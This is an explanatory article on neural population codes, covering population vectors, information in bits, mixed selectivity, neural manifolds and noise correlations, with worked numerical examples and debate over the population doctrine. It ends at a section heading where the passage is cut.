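# Neural population codes, synergy and redundancy, and what they show about distributed representations

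## What is a population code, and what does the population doctrine claim?

A population code carries information in the joint activity of many neurons. Brains use such codes to represent the direction of a moving object, an animal's position and the direction of an upcoming arm reach. Each neuron responds broadly and unreliably, so one neuron alone gives only a rough, ambiguous estimate, but a few hundred together can give a precise one. Many neuroscientists draw a broader conclusion, known as the *population doctrine*, that the population rather than the single neuron is the brain's basic unit of computation.

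Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, provides tools for describing how information is distributed across a population of neurons. One neuron may hold information that no other neuron holds. Information is redundant when several neurons each hold it, and synergistic when it is available only from several neurons in combination. Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to artificial neural networks, including large language models (the systems behind chatbots), because these networks also spread what they represent over many units.

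### Firing rates, tuning and noise

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. One spike looks much like another, so what can carry information is how many there are and when they come. The standard summary is the *firing rate*, the number of spikes per second, which experimenters often count over a few hundred milliseconds. (Exact spike timing matters in some circuits too, but most work on population codes uses rates.)

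A neuron's firing rate depends on what the animal senses or does. In area MT, a part of the monkey's visual cortex, a neuron might fire most when something moves to the right, less when it moves up and to the right, and hardly at all when it moves left. A graph of the neuron's average rate against direction is its *tuning curve*, and the direction at the peak is its *preferred direction*. Different neurons have different preferred directions, and their curves overlap a good deal, so motion in any direction excites many of them.

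A neuron that averages 20 spikes per second when the monkey sees a particular motion might produce 18 on one trial and 22 on the next. Part of this variation comes from random events inside the cell and part from circumstances that the experimenter does not control. Neuroscientists call all of it noise, and neurons share some of it. The animal has to act on a single trial, so it cannot average over fifty trials as an experimenter can.

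Representations differ in how many units take part in representing one item. A unit is any single element whose activity one can measure, here a neuron. In a *local* representation, each item has its own unit. In a *distributed* representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. A *sparse* representation lies in between, with only a few units active for any one item, though each unit may still help represent several items.

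Distributed codes can represent many more items than local codes. Ten units that can each be on or off represent ten items in a local code. They can represent 45 if each item switches on exactly two units, and 1,024 if any pattern is allowed. Distributed codes can also give similar items similar patterns, so that learning about one carries over to the other, and losing one neuron slightly degrades the representation of many items instead of eliminating one. But they can be ambiguous when two items are present at once. Suppose item A switches on units 1 and 2, B units 3 and 4, C units 1 and 3, and D units 2 and 4. Then A and B together produce the same activity as C and D together. This ambiguity is less common in sparse codes and never occurs in local ones.

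### Reading a direction from many neurons

The classic worked case is the *population vector*, which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues developed in the 1980s for the motor cortex, the region that helps to control movement. In their 1986 experiment monkeys pressed a button in front of them and then reached for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The experimenters recorded 282 neurons in the arm area. Of these, 224 followed a simple rule:

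$$\text{rate} = b + k\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, *b* is the baseline firing rate, and *k* sets how strongly direction changes the rate. For one cell, both *b* and *k* were about 17 spikes per second. That cell fired at about 35 spikes per second for movements in its preferred direction, at 17 for movements at right angles to it, and almost not at all for movements in the opposite direction. This tuning is very broad, and the team found no neurons that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

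To get a direction out of such cells, draw an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the neuron's current rate minus its baseline, and if the result is negative the arrow points the other way. Then add the arrows. Four invented neurons in a flat plane are enough to show how it works. Give each a baseline of 20 and a *k* of 15, and let the arm move at 30° above rightward:

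| Preferred direction | Average rate for this movement | Rate on one noisy trial | Trial rate minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 33.0 | 30 | +10 |
| 90° (up) | 27.5 | 29 | +9 |
| 180° (left) | 7.0 | 8 | −12 |
| 270° (down) | 12.5 | 13 | −7 |

The "left" neuron fires below its baseline, so its arrow flips and adds 12 to the rightward total, making it 22. Likewise, the "down" neuron adds 7 to the upward total, making it 16. The summed arrow points at 36°, six degrees off. The first neuron alone gives a worse estimate. Its rate of 30 corresponds to a movement 48° away from its preferred direction, which is wrong by 18°, and the rate would be the same whether the movement was 48° above rightward or 48° below.

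When the population vector was computed from 224 real neurons, the true direction of movement generally fell inside a 95% confidence cone around it. The vector also pointed in the direction of the coming movement while a trained monkey was still waiting for the signal to move.

The method uses only the preferred directions and ignores the noise and the exact shape of each tuning curve. An estimator that accounts for these can do better if the experimenter has enough data to measure them. The method also obscures the fact that the most active neuron is nearly useless for detecting a small change of direction. If the movement turns from 0° to 10°, the average rate of the "right" neuron above drops by only 0.2 spikes per second, because its tuning curve is flat at the peak, while the rate of the "up" neuron rises from its baseline by 2.6.

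### Information in bits

An error in degrees works for directions but not for, say, the identity of a face. Information theory offers a common currency. The *entropy* of a variable *S* measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s P(s)\log_2 P(s)$$

If a stimulus is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, the entropy of its position is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If it appears on the left nine times in ten, its position is less uncertain, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

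*Mutual information* is the average reduction in this uncertainty that comes from observing something else, such as a neuron's response *R*. It equals the entropy of the stimulus minus the entropy that remains once the response is known. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, a review of methods for studying neural populations, give an equivalent formula, here with *s* for the stimulus:

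$$I(S;R) = \sum_{s,r} P(s)\,P(r|s)\log_2\frac{P(r|s)}{P(r)}$$

If a neuron always fires for the left stimulus and never for the right, its response removes all uncertainty about the stimulus and so carries one bit. A neuron that fires on half the trials regardless of the stimulus carries zero bits. A neuron that correctly indicates the side on 90% of trials, whether the stimulus is left or right, carries 0.53 bits.

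If a second neuron is also correct on 90% of trials and its noise is independent of the first's, the two agree on 82% of trials. They are almost certainly right when they agree, but their responses give no information about the stimulus when they disagree. Together they carry 0.74 bits, more than either carries alone but well below the 1.06 bits their separate contributions add up to.

Mutual information captures any statistical dependence, linear or nonlinear. It measures how much an ideal decoder could learn from the response, but it doesn't show whether any part of the brain decodes the response that well.

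### Independent and correlated codes

Neuroscientists use "population code" for two different things. In an *independent population code*, the information comes from the tuning of the separate neurons, and an experimenter can reconstruct it by recording them one at a time. The usual example is place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure. Experimenters can record the cells on different days and then pool the recordings. The pooled activity of a few dozen cells gives the rat's position, which no single cell does. The population vector is also an independent code. It adds up contributions that depend only on each cell's own firing rate and preferred direction, so it does not use information about how the cells vary together.

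A *correlated population code* depends on how neurons vary together from moment to moment. For example, two neurons might each fire on half of all trials, whether the stimulus is A or B, but always fire or stay silent together for A and always do the opposite of each other for B. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the stimulus, but the pair carries one bit. Only simultaneous recording can reveal such a code, because pairing one neuron's trials from Monday with the other's from Tuesday destroys the relation between them.

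Real populations are much less tidy than this pair. But the distinction matters for the population doctrine, because an independent code requires many neurons but no interactions between them.

### The population doctrine and its rival

The term "population doctrine" is recent. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, reviewed results on shared variability, decoding, the dynamics of neural activity and artificial networks, and saw in them a trend toward treating populations as "the essential unit of computation in many brain regions". They called this a classic idea with new life. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, did not limit the doctrine to many regions, defining it as the belief that "the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation". They traced it back through Georgopoulos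 to Donald Hebb, who proposed in the 1940s that groups of neurons he called cell assemblies act together.

For Ebitz and Hayden, a population study is one in which the researcher treats the recorded cells as a partial view of one larger pattern of activity, however many electrodes were used. An older study would have treated them as a random sample of separate cells. Ebitz and Hayden's example comes from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, where the relative activity of the neurons indicates which object the animal is looking at. Jaegle and colleagues found that the overall size of the response, summed over every neuron regardless of what it prefers, predicts how well the animal will remember the object later. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that anyone working neuron by neuron would have added the cells up like this. They are probably right, though the sum is simple arithmetic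 on single-neuron rates, so the population view contributed only the idea of looking at the total.

The older view also has a founding text, the physiologist Horace Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation*, which set out five propositions he called dogmas. First, to understand the nervous system, one should look at interactions between cells, not anything coarser or finer. Second, sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Third, experience and development match neurons to patterns that recur in the world. Fourth, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Fifth, a higher firing rate in such a neuron indicates greater certainty that its pattern is present.

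Barlow proposed a sparse code in which several neurons are active at once, not one neuron per perception, and his first dogma is about interactions between neurons. The population doctrine conflicts instead with his fourth and fifth dogmas, according to which each high-level neuron has its own meaning that a physiologist can find by studying that neuron.

This approach had great success in the early visual system. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, describe its difficulties in the motor and association areas of the cortex, where the relation between a cell's firing and any one feature of a movement could change over time.

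The broadest recent evidence comes from *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, in which Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed recordings of more than 14,000 units in 43 regions of the mouse cortex, made while the animals all performed the same task. Neurons in primary sensory areas behaved like specialists. In the rest of the cortex, most neurons responded to combinations of variables (*mixed selectivity*), and they rarely duplicated one another. Any one variable is hard to decode from a single such neuron but easy to decode from a population, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Stefano Fusi, a senior member of the team, said that specialists exist but "they are the exceptions".

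That result counts against Barlow's fourth dogma as a general rule, at least in mice performing that task. The proportions might differ in another task, and the team wants to test this. Vaccari and colleagues point out that a neuron may look like a specialist only because nobody has tested it on enough variables. The likely error is therefore to overcount specialists, and correcting it would strengthen the team's conclusion.

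### A weak claim and a strong one

The doctrine's supporters sometimes switch between two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim is that a population carries more information than any of its neurons does alone. Hardly anyone denies this, since adding a neuron can never reduce the information available to an ideal reader. The claim is also compatible with Barlow's view that each perception involves several neurons. The population vector and the mouse recordings both support it.

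The strong claim is that the population is the unit of computation. On this view, the brain's operations apply to whole patterns of activity, and an account in terms of single neurons misses them. Successful decoding does not establish this, as Ebitz and Hayden themselves warn. Experimenters can decode the value of an option from activity in many brain regions, but the signal may be a by-product of choosing and have no function of its own.

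Correlated codes seem to offer better support for the population doctrine because their information exists only in the combination of neurons, but something still has to read that combination. In the two-neuron example above, a third neuron that fires only when both inputs fire would recover about 0.3 of the one bit, and a defender of the single-neuron view could say that this cell does the computing.

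Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* makes a related distinction between strong accounts, in which the path of population activity over time is itself the explanation, and weak accounts, in which that path is a useful summary of many interacting parts that still need to be identified. Many scientists don't take a side. Bayones and colleagues treat single-neuron and population descriptions as complementary levels. Vaccari and colleagues accept that function lies in populations but still call individual neurons the computing components of the network.

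### What single neurons can still show

Some recent defences of the single neuron rely on artificial neural networks. An *artificial neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The resulting number is its *activation*, the counterpart of a firing rate. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, each taking its inputs from earlier ones, and a layer's activations form a list of numbers that researchers can study as a population. A language model splits its text into short pieces called tokens and keeps such a list for each one. Between layers of neurons, *attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it has access to, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that token's list. As with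 biological neurons, researchers dispute how much a single artificial neuron means. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, holds that most of them are intelligible one by one.

Suppose one neuron responds to colour and another to shape, and the activity of the pair is plotted as a point on a plane. Rotating all the points by 45° about the origin makes both neurons respond to mixtures of colour and shape. The distances between points stay the same, and weighted sums of the two activities can recover as much information as before. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) addresses the worry that the tuning of single neurons might therefore have little to do with function, since rotation changes the tuning but preserves the similarity between activity patterns.

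The paper proves that, under certain conditions on how an efficient code must work, and if the tuning curves differ enough from one another, no rotation keeps the code optimal, so every optimal network has the same single-neuron tuning. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give the intuition. Firing rates cannot be negative, and spikes use energy. When two variables range independently of each other, the arrangement that uses the least energy under those limits gives each variable its own neuron, and a rotated version uses more.

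They also claim that tuning can reveal which algorithm a network uses. They borrow a toy problem in which a network must sort the four corners of a square into two classes. Opposite corners are in the same class, so no straight line separates the classes, but a third coordinate does, by an adjustable gap. When the gap is wide, the network learns to rely on the third coordinate and uses two neurons. When it is narrow, the network ignores that coordinate and devotes one neuron to each corner.

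Looking at individual neurons does separate the two solutions, but comparing the whole activity patterns probably would too, so the example doesn't show that looking at neurons is necessary, only that it can be enough. Whittington and Dorrell observe that place cells and grid cells (which fire at many regularly spaced spots) look much alike in a standard low-dimensional plot of population activity, but add that other population analyses would tell them apart. They also describe their general thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

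There is some direct evidence that tuning is not arbitrary. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, compared the directions in activity space that single units pick out. These directions were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs, and between brains and networks handling the same sense. If any rotation worked equally well, they should have differed haphazardly from one brain to the next. This result is in slight tension with the mouse results, since the simplest version of the efficiency argument predicts specialists and most of the mouse cortex consists of generalists. The two findings are compatible, though, because neurons can respond to mixtures that are the same in every animal.

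*Cellular computation and cognition* offers a different defence, based on what happens inside the cell. It argues that individual neurons compute and store far more than standard network models allow. If that is right, the firing rate captures only a small part of what a neuron does, and a population analysis based on rates misses the rest.

### Where a population ends

Another difficulty for the strong claim is that a unit of computation should have a boundary, and a population's boundary is hard to find. Mark Humphries observes in The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population* that in practice a "population" is whichever neurons the experimenter happened to record, from a few hundred with electrodes to as many as a million with calcium imaging (which films cells that glow when active). Anatomy offers little help in drawing the boundary, because neighbouring regions such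 as the primary sensory and motor areas for the body connect directly in both directions.

Humphries would prefer to define populations by influence, so that two groups count as separate when each affects the other only weakly. No established method does this yet, and the boundaries would change over time. In deep sleep, neurons across many millimetres of cortex start to oscillate together, so groups that were separate while the animal was awake would merge. Humphries concludes that the neural population is "a convenient fiction". This is not much of a problem for the weak claim, which holds for any set of neurons. But any figure in bits then applies only to the set chosen, and recording more cells, or different ones, can change it.

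## What can a population represent that its members cannot?

The joint activity of any set of recorded neurons has a geometry. If three neurons fire at 12, 30 and 5 spikes per second, those rates are the coordinates of a point in a space with three axes, one per neuron. With 200 neurons the space has 200 axes and nobody can draw it, but distances and angles work as they do in three dimensions. Neuroscientists call this space the population's *state space*. Each point in it is one pattern of activity across the recorded neurons, and as the activity changes, it traces a path through the space.

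This is only another way to write a list of firing rates. But the space makes some properties of a population much easier to see than they are neuron by neuron, such as which patterns never occur and which ones a simple decoder can tell apart.

### Manifolds, coding dimensions, subspaces and dynamics

Neurons' rates tend to rise and fall together, so the points usually fill only a small part of the space, called the *neural manifold*. For neurons that track which way an animal's head is facing, the manifold is a ring, because a full turn brings the activity back to where it started. Bayones and colleagues also list a line for the remembered frequency of a vibration and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) for grid cells.

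A *coding dimension* is a direction in the space along which activity changes with some variable. Ebitz and Hayden give the example of Cohen and Maunsell, who found a direction in the activity of V4, a visual area, that corresponded to attention. The position of the activity along this direction on a given trial predicted how quickly and accurately the monkey would detect a subtle visual change.

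Several directions together make a *subspace*. In the motor cortex, activity while an animal prepares a movement occupies a different subspace from activity during the movement, which may be how the animal can plan a reach without starting it.

*Dynamics* are the forces that move activity from one state to the next. They depend on the network's wiring and inputs. Some states are attractors, which pull nearby activity towards them. If a decision consists of settling into one of two attractors, a disturbance should have more effect early on than after the activity has settled. Experiments that disturbed decision-making regions in rodents had this result.

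The number of dimensions often causes confusion because there are two correct ways to count it. *Dimensionality* (Perich, 2026) compares a manifold to a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. The crane takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to find any word printed on the sheet. Perich calls the first number the embedding dimensionality and the second the intrinsic dimensionality. Researchers usually estimate the embedding dimensionality with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation in the data, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Applied to hundreds of grid cells, PCA gives about six dimensions. The torus inside those six dimensions is a surface, so its intrinsic dimensionality is two.

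### Exactly one of two

Suppose a light and a tone can each be on or off, which makes four conditions. Neuron A fires at 10 spikes per second when the light is on and is silent otherwise. Neuron B does the same for the tone. In a plot with one axis per neuron, the four conditions are the corners of a square.

Now suppose the animal should respond when exactly one of the two is on, a condition called *exclusive or*. A *linear decoder* takes a weighted sum of the neurons' rates, as an artificial neuron does with its inputs, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a cutoff. This is a reasonable first model of what a single downstream neuron can do. In the plot, the decoder is a straight boundary with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other.

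This is the square-sorting problem that Whittington and Dorrell borrowed, and no choice of weights and cutoff solves it. "Light only" and "tone only" are opposite corners of the square, and "neither" and "both" are the other two, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre of the square. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average over each pair, so it cannot be above the cutoff for both members of one pair and below it for both members of the other.

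More specialists don't help. Neither do neurons that respond to a weighted sum of light and tone (*linear mixed selectivity*), because they tilt or stretch the square but leave it flat. The decoder needs a neuron with *nonlinear* mixed selectivity, whose response to the two together differs from the sum of its responses to each. Let neuron C fire at 5 spikes per second when both are on and be silent otherwise:

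| Condition | A | B | C | A + B − 4C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tone only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A cutoff of 5 now gives the right answer every time, because adding neuron C lifts one corner of the square out of the plane. There are 16 ways to label the four conditions yes or no. A linear decoder can produce 14 of them from the flat square and all 16 with neuron C included.

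However, C adds no information in the sense of bits. If the neurons are noiseless, A and B already determine which condition holds, and a decoder that could multiply their rates would get the answer without C. (If the four conditions are equally likely, this is another case in which neither A nor B alone carries any information about the answer but the pair carries one bit.) C makes the answer easier for a simple decoder to extract, which mutual information does not measure. C is silent in three of the four conditions and does not give the answer by itself, although a defender of the single-neuron view could again credit it with the computing.

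Mice can solve a problem of this kind. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an experiment in which the location of a reward depended on the exclusive-or of a remembered cue and a visible one. Some neurons responded to just one of the possible trial types, much as C does, and a relatively small number of these cells accurately represented the direction of the reward. Neurons with the exclusive-or signal were spread across the posterior cortex in a gradient. The mice also needed activity in a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas to perform well, particularly when they had to combine the remembered cue with the visible one.

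Mixing variables may be useful even when no task requires the combination. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* finds, without assuming a linear decoder, that such codes also protect information against noise, and predicts that they are common throughout the brain. The evidence that Vaccari and colleagues review mostly supports this prediction, though mixing is sometimes partial. For example, in one part of a paralysed patient's parietal cortex, separate groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, the neurons mixed the side of the body with whether the patient was imagining or attempting a movement.

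### Counting the decoders that work

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) looked for the same advantage in the monkey's prefrontal cortex, a region involved in rules and planning. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the objects and their order. Then they either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions.

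Many of the neurons responded to seemingly disordered mixtures of these variables. The team could decode each variable from the population even after removing every neuron's selectivity for that variable from the data. This is possible because a neuron may raise its firing rate in response to the light when the tone is on and lower it by the same amount when the tone is off, so that its average rate is the same whether the light is on or off.

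To measure dimensionality, the team counted how many different yes-or-no labellings of the conditions a linear decoder could learn from the recorded activity. In the light-and-tone example, the count is 14 without neuron C and 16 with it, but the gap grows quickly with the number of conditions. There are nearly 17 million ways to label 24 conditions. If each neuron specialised in the first object, the second object or the kind of test, a linear decoder could learn fewer than 5% of these labellings, however many neurons the population had. It could learn many more from the recorded prefrontal population.

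The number of dimensions fell on trials when the monkeys made a mistake, which suggests that the monkeys needed the extra dimensions to do the task. This result made the paper famous.

Ebitz and Hayden object that a decoder can fail either because a dimension has vanished or because the responses are noisier. Some errors happen when an animal is exploring its options rather than following a rule, and exploration makes prefrontal activity noisier. Other studies have even found that dimensionality increases during exploration.

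The four-condition example shows why noise is a serious alternative explanation. The widest straight gap between "light on" and "light off" is 10 spikes per second, but the gap for "exactly one" is only about 2.4, because C responds weakly. Moderate noise would therefore make the "exactly one" decoder unreliable while barely affecting the "light on" decoder. If responses were noisier on error trials, fewer decoders would work on those trials even if the average responses were unchanged. Showing that simple variables remain readable when the monkey errs would therefore not rule out noise. That would require comparing the average patterns themselves or matching the noise between correct and error trials.

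### Codes that carry over to new situations

High dimensionality can also make it harder for a decoder to generalize. Suppose a decoder learns to detect the light using only trials on which the tone is on, and places its boundary midway between the two patterns in those trials. If C fires at 5 spikes per second when both are on, the decoder relies mostly on A and still works when the tone is off. If C fires at 20, the decoder relies mostly on C, which never fires when the tone is off, so it classifies the light as off even when it is on. A stronger response from C makes the combination of light and tone easier to decode, but in this example, a response above 10 spikes per second prevents the decoder from detecting the light when the tone is off.

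At one extreme, each condition has its own random pattern of activity. Given enough neurons, a linear decoder can then learn any grouping of the conditions, but nothing it learns from some conditions applies to others. At the other extreme, the conditions form the flat square, and a linear decoder can apply everything it learns about the light in some conditions to the others but can't learn "exactly one". Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, asked where real populations lie between these extremes.

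Their monkeys learned to release a button for two pictures and keep holding it for two others. A correct response earned a reward for some pictures and only avoided a time-out for others. After 50 to 70 trials the rules for all four pictures changed at once, without any signal, and later they changed back. Once the monkeys had met the new rules on one or more pictures, they did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under those rules. They had evidently learned that there were two contexts, although nothing on the screen indicated which was in force.

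Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to context, reward and action, and the rest are arbitrary. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex and tested each division in two ways. In the first test, they trained a decoder on some trials from every condition and tested it on new trials from the same conditions. In the second, called *cross-condition generalisation*, they trained the decoder on some conditions and tested it on conditions left out of training. For example, they could train it to distinguish the contexts on rewarded trials and test it on unrewarded ones.

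Just before a new picture appeared, the ordinary decoder could read nearly all 35 divisions of the previous trial's conditions in all three areas. Its accuracy averaged 70 to 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Very few of the divisions generalised across conditions. Context and reward did so in all three areas. Action did so in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although the ordinary decoder could read it there too. After the picture appeared, the ordinary decoder identified the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but generalisation across conditions there was no better than chance.

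The populations largely avoided the trade-off. Bernardi and colleagues compared them with an artificial version in which the eight conditions sat at the corners of a perfect box, with side lengths adjusted to reproduce the generalisation they had measured. The box allowed fewer arbitrary divisions than the real populations. The real arrangement was more like a box distorted enough to make combinations readable, but not so much that context and reward stopped generalising, like the light-and-tone population with a weakly responding C. This did not depend on specialists, since neurons with mixed selectivity also contributed.

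When the monkeys made errors, generalisation for context fell by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding also fell, by about 7 points in the hippocampus and 5 to 6 in the prefrontal areas, but the uncertainty around those figures was about three times as large as for generalisation, and the team reports that the fall was not significant. Although that difference seems to tie behaviour to the geometry and not just to the amount of information, the results are compatible with a similar decline in both measures, so greater noise remains a possible explanation here too.

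The same geometry appeared in a small artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as larger than 4 or not. After training, linear decoders could read out all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four from the network's last hidden layer, but only the decoders for the two trained splits generalised. Training a network on a variable can therefore be enough to make it represent that variable with this geometry.

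Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in people. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, they recorded neurons in patients who used a joystick to chase prey and avoid predators in a video game. Individual neurons responded to mixtures of the player's position, the positions of prey and predator, and gaze direction. The geometry of the population's activity kept these variables distinct while allowing generalisation between them.

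### Are neural manifolds real?

Perich and Narain (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, hold that manifolds describe "a meaningful biological entity", the collective states a population can reach given its wiring and the animal's behaviour. The alternative is that manifolds are mostly products of analysis methods and simple experiments.

There are good reasons to doubt that low-dimensional recordings reflect a limit in the brain itself. An animal that makes the same few reaches all day has little opportunity to produce varied activity. PCA always returns axes at right angles to one another, so finding such axes is not evidence about the brain, as Bayones and colleagues caution. Short recordings also look low-dimensional whatever the brain is doing. Cortical activity typically changes little over about a tenth of a second, and a reach lasts about a second, so a single reach supplies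 only about ten independent patterns. Ten patterns can vary along at most nine dimensions, even if hundreds of neurons are recorded.

Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested the last point quantitatively. They calculated the dimensionality that a randomly connected network should show in a recording of realistic length, and it agreed with measurements from the monkey's motor cortex. Low dimensionality is therefore no evidence that the brain's wiring is specially organised. The low dimensionality can still be real, because interactions between neurons restrict activity even in a random network. According to their calculations, a better test would compare how activity fluctuates around its average in two different behaviours. The shape of the fluctuations can differ a great deal even when the averages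 are similar, and it is more sensitive to how the network is connected.

Low dimensionality is not universal either. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* estimates that visual responses to a large set of natural images need about 150 dimensions, and finds no truly low-dimensional organisation even for simple gratings. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* requires only that activity stay on a smooth, continuous surface with fewer intrinsic dimensions than there are neurons. With enough neurons, 150 dimensions would qualify. This looser definition keeps the idea of a manifold applicable but makes it less informative, because a population of thousands could hardly fail the condition on dimensionality.

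Bayones and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling something a manifold. Its shape should recur across sessions or animals, it should have structure that flat projections miss, and it should demonstrably constrain what the population does. Otherwise they prefer "subspace". The head-direction ring is a strong candidate because it persists without sensory input, so it is not just a copy of what the animal is currently sensing.

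The best evidence that populations are constrained comes from brain-computer interfaces, in which a monkey moves a cursor with its neural activity and the experimenter decides which patterns move it where. These experiments can test which patterns a monkey is able to produce, while an ordinary recording shows only those it did produce. When Sadtler and colleagues changed the rule that converted activity into movement, monkeys learned the new rule more easily if it required patterns on their existing manifold than if it required patterns outside it. Ebitz and Hayden add that patterns off the manifold may be rare rather than impossible.

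In a more recent experiment on the order of the patterns, researchers in Pittsburgh challenged monkeys to produce their usual sequences of neural activity in reverse. The monkeys could not do it, even with feedback and a reward for succeeding. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural population activity is a one way highway* reports that activity has to follow specific sequences. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes more cautiously that these time courses cannot change rapidly, which leaves open whether months of practice could change them.

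So some manifolds reflect real limits on what a population can do, at least over the hours of an experiment. It is harder to say whether the manifold explains those limits. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) contrasts accounts based on manifolds with accounts based on the connections between particular neurons. If the connections stop a monkey from producing its neural activity in reverse order, the manifold summarizes their effect, and a supporter of the single-neuron view can accept all of these results.

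## How does shared noise change what a population can tell?

When an animal sees the same stimulus many times, the population's activity lands on a different point in the state space each time. Each stimulus therefore corresponds to a cloud of points, and two stimuli are hard to tell apart when their clouds overlap. If every neuron's noise were independent, adding neurons would average it out. But neurons share some of their noise, which stretches the cloud in particular directions. Depending on the direction, this can make two stimuli harder or easier to distinguish. (Most artificial networks produce the same activity whenever they receive the same input, so they have no clouds of this kind.)

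### Two neurons with shared noise

Two neurons can be similar in two ways. Their *signal correlation* is high if the same stimuli excite both of them on average. Their *noise correlation* is high if both tend to fire more than usual on the same trials when the stimulus is held fixed. A correlation of 1 means they fluctuate in perfect step, and 0 means their fluctuations are unrelated. *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, a 2016 review by Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, reports average noise correlations in the cortex of about 0.01 to 0.2.

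Suppose each of two neurons has noise with a variance of 1, and switching from stimulus A to stimulus B changes each neuron's average response by 1. Discriminability, *d′*, is a standard measure of how well responses separate two stimuli. It is the distance between the average responses divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Its square is more convenient because it adds across neurons with independent noise. One of these neurons has a squared discriminability of 1, and the two together have 2 if their noise is independent.

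With a noise correlation of 0.5, the pair's discriminability depends on whether both neurons prefer the same stimulus. If both prefer B, the best decoder adds their responses. Switching the stimulus changes the sum by 2, but the shared noise also adds up, so the variance is 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.5) = 3 and the squared discriminability is 2²/3, or about 1.33. If one neuron prefers A and the other B, the best decoder subtracts one response from the other. The difference still changes by 2, but much of the shared noise cancels, so the variance is 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.5) = 1 and the squared discriminability is 4.

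| Pair | Change in decoder's output | Noise variance | Squared discriminability | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| Correlation 0.5, same preference | 2 | 3 | 1.33 | 72% |
| Correlation 0.5, opposite preferences | 2 | 1 | 4 | 84% |

The accuracies assume bell-shaped noise and equally likely stimuli. One neuron alone would give 69% accuracy. For a pair with noise correlation ρ, the squared discriminability is 2/(1+ρ) if the neurons have the same preference and 2/(1−ρ) if they have opposite preferences. *Net synergy* is a similar comparison, in bits, of a pair with its individual neurons.

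In the state space, the *signal axis* is the line through the average responses to the two stimuli, and the *noise axis* is the direction in which responses to a single stimulus vary most. The angle between them is the *signal-noise angle*. Here the noise axis is the diagonal along which both neurons' rates rise together, with a variance of 1.5 along it and 0.5 at right angles to it. When the neurons share a preference, the signal axis is the same diagonal, so the angle is 0° and the noise is largest in the direction that separates the two stimuli. When they have opposite preferences, the angle is 90°. If the distance between the average responses stays the same, the correlation hurts decoding below 30°, has no effect at 30°, and helps above 30°.

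*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) shows how a decoder can use a neuron that does not respond to the stimulus to remove noise from one that does. If the two neurons' noise has a correlation of 0.5, adding the unresponsive neuron raises the squared discriminability from 1 to 1.33. A second neuron that does respond to the stimulus may add nothing. With the same noise correlation, if its average response changes by 0.5 in the same direction as the first neuron's, the squared discriminability stays at 1.

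These examples assume that the noise correlation is the same for both stimuli. A correlation that changes with the stimulus can itself carry information, as in the earlier two-neuron example of a correlated code. A linear decoder of the two rates cannot use that information.

### Why adding neurons can stop helping

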